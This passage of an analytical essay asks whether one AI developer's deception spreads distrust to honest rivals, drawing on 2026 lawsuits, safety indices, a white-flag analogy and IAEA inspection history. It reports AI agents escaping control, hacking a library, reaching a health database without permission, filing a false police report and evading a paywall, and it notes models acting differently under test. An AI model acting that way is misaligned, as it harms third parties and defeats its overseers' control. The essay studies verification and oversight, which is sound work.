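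The strong claim is only about the first row. If people distrusted every AI company because the technology seemed hard to control, that would give the claim little support.

### Lawsuits and inquiries that reach several companies

In November 2026, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco, seeking to stop them from developing more advanced models. The suit looks at first like distrust of one company spreading to the others, because Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with the escape of OpenAI's agents in July and then accuses all five companies of endangering the public.

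Besides OpenAI's failure, the plaintiffs cite reports that several companies were investigating first dozens, then hundreds and finally thousands of similar events. They mention four incidents. The news stories they cite link OpenAI to an attempt to hack a university's digital library and to unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. They link Anthropic to a false report to the Philadelphia police and to an agent that got around a paywall to reach vote data in Georgia. So the plaintiffs had evidence about at least two of the five defendants.

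For Google, Meta and SpaceX, the plaintiffs rely in their opening pages on the companies' own warnings. They quote Elon Musk on "summoning the demon", a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could permanently destroy humanity, and Mark Zuckerberg on keeping humans in control. The plaintiffs believe these warnings. They write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," and call the defendants "frank" about the danger.

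The plaintiffs accept what the companies say about the risk but doubt that the companies can control it, which is almost the opposite of what happens after a false white flag. The suit is good evidence that an accident at one developer can bring legal trouble for others, but poor evidence that a deception can.

So far, the accusations closest to deception have not spread beyond the company accused. California's suit over misleading assurances names only OpenAI. In October, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI alone, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the attorneys general used New Mexico's consumer-protection case against Meta as a template. A legal strategy that works against one company can therefore make it easier to sue another, but the states still have to show what the second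 company did.

Politicians have involved a wider range of organisations. On 15 September, the science committee of the US House of Representatives held a briefing on AI systems escaping control. EconoTimes reports that the committee met representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and Hugging Face. The group included the victim of the July attack and an evaluator, so the invitation did not imply that everyone invited was under suspicion.

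Byrne's second letter comes closer to blaming the whole industry for one company's behaviour. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning for the refusal "reinforces concerns" that frontier AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. But Anthropic had refused him openly and given its reasons, so he was not reacting to a lie.

Byrne could ask for METR's assessment in his letter because Anthropic had given METR access and allowed it to say that evidence was missing. A developer that had kept evaluators out would have had no such document for him to request. If openness mainly attracts demands and criticism, other developers may offer less of it, even if everyone believes what they say.

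### Did weakened pledges damage every framework?

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, grades developers on their safety practices. In July 2026, it reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached certain dangers. Its reviewers called this moving the goalposts and argued that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

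The statement could describe spillover, or it could describe companies acting separately. If four of the largest developers each weaken their own framework, frameworks are weaker across much of the industry, even if outsiders judge each company entirely on its own record. Spillover would require a company that kept its promise to lose trust because others broke theirs. The reviewers do not seem to have tested for this.

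In its longer summary of the index, the Future of Life Institute (2026) notes that some companies' stated reason was that their promises depended on what competitors did. One company's retreat can therefore cause another's without any loss of trust.

Suppose a developer gains goodwill worth 20 by keeping a promise to pause. Pausing costs it 10 in lost business if its main rival pauses too, and 40 if the rival doesn't. While the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the rival would also pause, it expects a cost of 16 and keeps its promise. Then the rival openly drops its own pledge, and the developer lowers its estimate to 20%. The expected cost rises to 34, so the developer drops its promise too.

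No one in this example has lied or stopped believing anyone else. A law requiring both companies to pause would help, but better audits would not, because both companies' intentions are already clear. If competition explains most of the weakened pledges, regulators who concentrate on catching liars will miss the main reason commitments are failing.

The reviewers' overall judgement is also open to doubt. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long demanded aggressive action on AI, and that its panel includes several prominent researchers who share its concerns. The seven reviewers worked mostly from public documents and a questionnaire that four of the nine companies did not answer. Mistral, a French developer that received a failing grade, objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models and let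 customers add their own safeguards. These doubts don't make the finding about weakened pledges wrong, since the documents are public, but they make the "across the board" judgement more an informed opinion than a measurement.

### Outsiders still tell developers apart

The institute's grades suggest that experts have not judged all the developers alike. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top three scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that in the previous edition the institute found that the top performers were widening their lead.

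Jennifer Wang and colleagues found similar differences in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They scored 16 companies on what each had publicly done to meet the eight commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on the commitment to prevent theft of the files that contain a model.

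These gaps show that people who read the documents can distinguish between companies, which should limit the damage when one of them lies. But a lie could still have lowered trust in honest companies, because the gaps stay the same if every score falls by the same amount. If outsiders would have given two honest developers 80 and 50 points, and a scandal elsewhere took 10 points from each, they would score 70 and 40, still 30 points apart.

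Neither set of grades can show how OpenAI's troubles affected its rivals, because both came out too early. Wang and colleagues published their scores a year before the attack on Hugging Face, and the institute's index appeared in early July, before the attack became public. The graders are also unusually well informed, whereas a hospital manager who buys an AI system may know only that "an AI company" misled people about its tests, much as most Americans once judged chemical companies by the name of their industry.

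### One disclosure that led to another

According to premise 4, honest companies should put less into safety signals once those signals stop earning trust. After OpenAI revealed what its agents had done, Anthropic put more into them. It searched its own records for similar cases and reported incidents it found. In September it promised to let evaluators work inside the company, and in October it gave METR access on terms that went well beyond its earlier ones.

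One explanation is that suspicion made proof more valuable. A company gains little by letting in an evaluator when customers already assume that every developer is careful, but once they doubt this, a company with a good record can gain a lot by showing it. Distrust can therefore improve honest signalling for a while, as long as outsiders can check the new signals and reward the companies that give them.

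Anthropic may have had other motives. A developer that expects regulators or journalists to look for incidents has good reason to find and announce its own first. Anthropic had also promised outside checks when it signed the White House Accord. One company's response is weak evidence about the rest. Anthropic has urged every frontier developer to accept evaluators on similar terms, but its own participation is still voluntary.

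The rewards are also uncertain. The plaintiffs in the November suit list incidents involving Anthropic's models next to OpenAI's, and a company that looks hard for its own failures will give its opponents more material. If outsiders treat every reported incident as proof of bad conduct, a developer with poor monitoring and no reports may appear safer than one with good monitoring and twenty reports. Fear of lawsuits could then reduce honest reporting even if no one has lied.

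### How to measure the spread

Lawsuits and expert grades are indirect evidence, because neither measures how much people trust a developer before and after another one fails. A survey could measure this trust by asking the same people about several named companies at regular intervals. If a regulator proved that one company had invented a test result, researchers could compare how trust changed in similar and dissimilar companies, as Bachmann and colleagues did with German and non-German cars.

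Researchers could separate the causes better with an experiment that randomly divides people into four groups. The first would read that developer A had faked a safety test, the second that A's agents had escaped despite sincere precautions, and the third that A had dropped a promise because of competition. The fourth would read nothing about A. Everyone would then see the same test report from developer B and say whether they believed it. If 60% of those who had read nothing about A believed the report, compared with 57% of those who had read about the escape and 45% of those who had read about the faked test, the deception would have reduced belief in B's report by 15 percentage points and the accident by only 3.

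The researchers could then tell half of each group that an independent evaluator had confirmed B's result. If that removed most of the 15-point loss, shared verification could protect honest developers from a dishonest one. If it made no difference, people probably distrust the evaluator too. The study could also include officials and corporate buyers alongside the general public, because a few dozen such officials and buyers may decide whether a developer benefits from its safety claims.

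## Where the comparison with combatants fails

An AI developer that publishes a test result is in a very different position from a soldier who raises a white flag. Some of the differences make one developer's lie less likely to hurt other developers, but a few make it more likely.

### Named companies, and few of them

A captor usually recognizes a surrendering soldier only by his enemy uniform, and does not know his name, his record, or whether his unit feigned surrender last week. An AI developer, by contrast, puts its name on its safety reports, so anyone who catches it lying knows which company to blame. This makes spillover less likely and weakens premise 2, that receivers who discover one false signal discount the same signal from others.

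Being able to name the deceiver only partly protects trust in others. American car buyers could tell a BMW from a Volkswagen, but they still turned away from other German makers after the emissions scandal, perhaps because they did not know whether only Volkswagen was at fault.

The small number of developers is also relevant to premise 2, but there it makes spillover more likely. Six companies signed the White House Accord, so if one had faked its tests, that would be 17% of the signatories. In the earlier Gulf War illustration, 20 false surrenders among 20,000 came to only 0.1%.

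The size of this effect depends on whether outsiders count companies or test results. If the six companies had published 300 results, one false result would be only 0.3% of the total. Counting results makes sense if one team acted alone, but counting companies makes more sense if the leaders ordered the lie. A small industry is also easier to investigate, because a regulator could send inspectors to the other five companies, while no army could look into 20,000 surrenders.

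### More time to decide

Premise 1, that receivers must act before they can check a signal, holds for soldiers under fire but often not for regulators. An authority with legal power over a release can hold a model back until testers have finished, and a hospital can keep its old software for another month. Spillover is less likely when people have time, because they can respond to doubt by checking the claim instead of rejecting it.

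Time is of little use to outsiders who lack power and access. The US government's scheme gives it up to 30 days with a new model, but only if the developer agrees. METR's large assessment of Anthropic took about three months, and a developer may release another model in that time. Waiting would not have helped outsiders check OpenAI's assurances about its sandboxes, because they could not inspect the sandboxes.

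### Who has to believe the signal

Soldiers surrender to an enemy who may have just lost friends and may kill them. AI developers mostly make safety claims to governments, customers and the public. This difference affects premise 3, that honest senders lose a benefit, and on the whole makes spillover less likely. At Cagnicourt, Canadian soldiers killed Germans who had no part in the trick that killed their officer. A procurement manager who reads about a faked test has much less reason to punish another company for it.

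Customers may even trust safety claims too readily, because other people bear much of the harm from a false one. Suppose a buyer gains 1 from a safe model and loses 2 from an unsafe one, while the public loses another 18 from the unsafe model. The buyer will accept a safety claim if the chance that it is false is below 1/3. If the buyer had to bear the public's losses too, the threshold would be 1/21, or about 5%. So when the chance is between 5% and 33%, the buyer accepts claims that the public would want it to refuse. Ferguson's captors, who took the risk themselves, did the opposite and refused surrenders that their army wanted them to accept.

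Campaigners who want to stop all advanced AI development do gain from spreading distrust, so they have a reason to present one company's lie as typical, much as the Taliban did with vaccinators. Distrust is therefore more likely to spread to other companies among people who get their AI news from such groups.

### Promises about the future

A surrender ends a threat once the captors have searched and disarmed the prisoner. A safety pledge covers models the developer hasn't built yet, and it is a pledge the developer can revise. This is a problem for premise 5, that AI safety signals work like surrenders, because outsiders have to judge both whether the developer means the pledge now and whether it will keep it under pressure.

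A developer that retreats from a pledge can make outsiders doubt other pledges, even if it deceived no one. But people who already expect companies to revise their pledges learn less from the next broken one.

Test results are closer to surrenders because they describe something that has already happened, but they go out of date. A developer that proved its spring model safe has to convince outsiders again about its autumn model, and by then a rival's scandal may have made them more sceptical.

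### What happens to an honest developer

The biggest difference concerns premise 3. An honest soldier may die if the enemy refuses to believe his surrender. If a regulator refuses to believe an honest developer, the developer has to answer more questions, run more tests and perhaps release its model late. This costs the developer money but may make the public safer.

Sincerity also counts for less in AI. A soldier who means to surrender is no longer a danger, but a developer can sincerely believe that its model is safe and be wrong. Suppose that 100 new models include two whose developers lied about serious faults and five whose developers honestly missed them. A regulator that looks only for lies will find at most two dangerous models. If a scandal leads it to test all 100, using tests that catch four faults in five, it can expect to find five or six of the seven, including four from honest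 developers.

An exposed lie could therefore leave a shared verification regime stronger than before. Nuclear inspection in the 1990s is the best example.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. They let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, check that they use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers in Iraq, and they discovered a large secret nuclear weapons programme.

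Iraq had done some of its secret work at a site that inspectors visited. According to Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues' *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (2010), Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory at its Al Tuwaitha research centre. In other buildings there, it separated plutonium and tested equipment for enriching uranium. It was also building or running larger plants elsewhere in the country.

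The inspectors' task had been too narrow. The old agreements concentrated on whether a country had diverted nuclear material it had declared, and gave the IAEA little chance to find out whether the declaration was complete. The agency could ask for a special inspection of other places, but this had come to seem so confrontational that it needed a compelling case first. In 1997, member states agreed on the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text that each country could add to its existing agreement. Together with a 1992 change to the rules on new plants, it closed many of the gaps that Iraq had used.

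| What Iraq exploited | Under the old rules | Under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared buildings on a declared site | Inspectors could routinely visit only agreed points inside declared facilities | Inspectors can go anywhere on the site |
| Uranium in its early stages of processing | The IAEA learned little about home-produced ore concentrate | Countries report on uranium from the mine onwards |
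| Workshops that handled no nuclear material | Countries did not have to report them | Countries report specified work, such as making centrifuge parts, and inspectors can follow up questions |
| Imported equipment | Exporters did not have to tell the IAEA | Countries report exports of specially designed nuclear equipment |
| Plants under construction | Countries could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived | Countries report a plant once they decide to build it (the 1992 change) |

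Inspectors also gained the right to take environmental samples outside declared facilities. Traces of material can reveal work that a government has hidden. The Protocol normally requires a day's notice of a visit, but two hours can be enough for a building on a site that inspectors are already visiting.

#### Why the scandal strengthened the system

Investigators in Iraq discovered both the deception and how it had worked. Member states could then identify and fix the rule that had allowed each part of it. A patrol that survives a false surrender learns much less, because it already knew that a man with raised hands might have a pistol.

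Most members also stood to gain from stricter checks. A country with no secret programme would have to accept more paperwork and more inspections, but so would its neighbours, and it had reason to want to know what they were doing. An honest soldier gains nothing when the enemy becomes more suspicious of his side.

Rosenthal and colleagues also credit strong American leadership, steady technical work by the IAEA and shared alarm about Iraq, which had lost a war and could not influence the talks. The countries with nuclear weapons agreed to accept at least some of the measures themselves. The negotiators also cut costs by dropping an earlier proposal for countries to report imports as well as exports, with the IAEA checking both. Rosenthal and colleagues wrote their history for the US Department of Energy, so they may overstate the American role, but their list suggests that a scandal alone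 would not have been enough.

South Africa shows how suspicion can bring out the truth. It joined the NPT in July 1991, when inspectors were becoming more demanding because of the news from Iraq. Its first declaration did not mention that it had once built nuclear weapons, but it let inspectors go wherever they thought necessary. They asked about an abandoned facility and about a test shaft in the Kalahari Desert, which was covered by a concrete pad used for vehicle maintenance. Their questions contributed to South Africa's decision in 1993 to reveal that it had built and dismantled six bombs. It then invited the IAEA to verify this.

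#### When an honest denial looked like another trick

Iraq's later history suggests that doubt can lead to false conclusions as well as to more tests. In 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Investigators found after the 2003 invasion that it had not tried to do so since 1991. *Case Study*, the chapter on Iraq in a US presidential commission's report on the failure, blames poor intelligence work, including the way analysts used Iraq's record of deception.

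Iraq had been trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. It said they were for rockets, which was very probably true, since they matched the tubes in rockets it had declared to inspectors in 1996. Most of the agencies thought they were for enriching uranium and called Iraq's explanation a cover story. The commission accepted that analysts had good reason to suspect Iraq at first. But some analysts came to treat any evidence against their theory as proof that Iraq was still hiding something, so Iraq had almost no way to clear itself.

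Iraq had made this worse. According to passages from a CIA retrospective that Time published, Iraqi leaders panicked when inspections were more intrusive than they expected, and secretly destroyed much of what they had not declared, along with the evidence. Iraq's later attempts to be more open were genuine but clumsy, and they seemed to confirm that it was good at concealment.

The country that suffered from disbelief was the one that had lied, so this was not spillover. The case still shows that extra checks protect an honest sender only if a check can clear it and the receiver will accept the result. A developer that has deleted its test logs may be unable to prove that it ran the tests. Models do sometimes behave differently under test, but a regulator that treats every clean result as a sign of deception can never be satisfied. The regulator could reduce this risk by deciding beforehand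 which results would end an investigation.

### Stricter checks need willing members

A serious objection to the optimistic reading of the 1990s is that inspectors could use their new powers only in countries that accepted them, and the countries with something to hide had the most reason to refuse.

North Korea did this while the reforms were under way. In 1992, samples from one of its plants contradicted its account of how much plutonium it had separated. Satellite images suggested that it had disguised two waste stores that might have shown the true amount. When the IAEA demanded a special inspection, North Korea refused and threatened to leave the NPT, and the Security Council could not make it comply.

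According to *The Negotiation of the Model Additional Protocol*, the second volume of the history by Rosenthal and colleagues, the IAEA's staff told member states in 1995 that countries could already allow extra checks voluntarily. But the staff wanted something more stable, because a country could withdraw its permission.

Iran shows the difference. It signed the Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of the United* (2026), Iran applied the protocol provisionally until February 2006, later resumed, and stopped again in February 2021. Inspections under its older, binding agreement continued for four more years, until they largely ended in June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites. By then, the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of that agreement.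 Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation, which the IAEA said Iran had no right to suspend. By November 2026, inspectors had returned to only one facility, the Bushehr power station, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026).

Iran's dispute with other governments went far beyond inspections, so its behaviour cannot show how an AI company would respond to a rival's scandal. But the voluntary checks ended first, and most of the binding ones continued until a war stopped them.

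Many other countries never accepted the stricter checks. At the end of 2024, 47 countries had a full inspection agreement with the IAEA but no Additional Protocol in force, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Countries that do accept the checks can wait a long time for the benefit, which is the IAEA's "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The IAEA had reached that conclusion for 75 countries and was still evaluating another 63 that had both agreements in force, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

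AI developers could make a similar calculation. Suppose a developer gains 10 from a voluntary audit scheme that costs it 6. After another member's scandal, the auditors double their checks and the cost rises to 12. Even an honest developer will now leave, unless passing the stricter audit earns it more than 12 or leaving carries a large enough penalty. If the honest developers leave, the public will also lose the information that audits provided about their models.

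The reply is strongest against voluntary arrangements such as the White House Accord. It is weaker in the European Union, where a company that leaves the code of practice still has to comply with the AI Act. A government that wants to respond to a scandal with stricter checks may therefore first need to make membership compulsory or leaving expensive.

### If nobody could tell developers apart

A thought experiment can show how much of the protection comes from names and how much from time. Suppose an online marketplace sells models from ten developers under one brand. Each model has the same certificate stating that it passed its safety tests. A journalist then proves that exactly one developer faked its tests, but cannot find out which.

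A buyer gains 1 from a safe model and loses 10 from an unsafe one. Before the story, the buyer thought 2% of certificates were false, and now thinks 10% are. The buyer can pay 0.2 for a test that exposes four out of five false certificates and never fails a safe model. The table gives the buyer's expected gain from each choice.

| | Before the story | After the story |
|---|---|---|
| Buy without testing | 0.78 | −0.10 |
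| Test first, then buy if the model passes | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

In this example, a buyer who has to decide at once faces the same dilemma as the captor and will refuse all ten models, so nine honest developers lose the sale because of one liar. A buyer with time to test will keep buying from the honest developers, even though nobody knows at the start which ones they are, but it will check models that it would previously have taken on trust.

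The result depends on the price of the test. If the price is above 0.7, testing costs more than the buyer can expect to gain from it, so the buyer refuses everything after all. A small clinic might be in that position even if a national regulator is not.

Unlike soldiers, honest developers can also leave the shared brand and publish their own test records. A dishonest developer cannot do this without risking exposure, so buyers will suspect any developer that doesn't publish. Buyers would probably still be unable to tell honest developers from dishonest ones only if separate proof cost too much or buyers could not understand it.

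### If rival states declared a pause

The white flag is a much better comparison when rival governments are making the claims. Suppose three states with advanced AI industries each declare that they have stopped training more powerful models. Two are telling the truth, but intelligence services discover that the third kept training in secret. Each of the two honest states then has a few weeks to decide whether to keep believing the other.

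Both states know exactly who made each declaration, but most of the other differences from combatants disappear. Each is signalling to a rival that would suffer if the signal were false. No court has power over both, and they have hardly any earlier pauses to learn from. Wrongly doubting the other side also ends the pause rather than merely causing extra tests.

Suppose each state, like the captor in the first example, risks losing 10 to gain 1, so it will keep the pause only while it thinks the chance of cheating is below 9.1%. If the third state's lie raises each side's estimate from 5% to 12%, both start training again. Each then sees the other resume, which seems to confirm its suspicion. The lie has ended an honest pause between two states that had nothing to do with it, as expected from premises 2 to 4.

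Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines a related case, in which the NATO countries and China agree to cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Finke assumes that no member can shut down another's computers, so states would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Members could withdraw at four months' notice. Finke chose that period partly because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, and members might need to respond to an outsider that was catching up.

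Nuclear-style inspection would be too slow for such a case. In 1993, the IAEA's board gave North Korea three months to admit inspectors, and North Korea refused. A state that waited three months for an answer about a suspicious data centre might have only a month left before a new data centre was ready. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) advises caution about copying the IAEA, in part because AI develops faster than diplomacy moves.

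The state that is ahead can wait longer without falling behind. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If China were cheating during a two-month inspection, the United States might therefore lose only part of its lead. China would have no such margin if the United States were cheating, so it might abandon the pause sooner.

Inspectors would have something physical to look at. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) answers the objection that software is intangible by noting that training a leading model takes very expensive equipment and a lot of energy. But Iraq hid its work beside buildings that inspectors were visiting, and a state could likewise run a forbidden training job in a known data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that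 many of the ideal technical methods for detecting this were not yet feasible, though physical inspections could often substitute for them.

If the two states already had inspectors in each other's data centres, they could check for secret training runs before the pause collapsed. Suppose an inspection detects four out of five secret runs and never wrongly flags an honest state. If a rival passes, the probability that it is cheating falls from 12% to about 2.7%, and both states can keep to the pause. They would have to agree on access while they still trusted each other, because the few weeks after the third state's lie was discovered would probably be too short to negotiate it.
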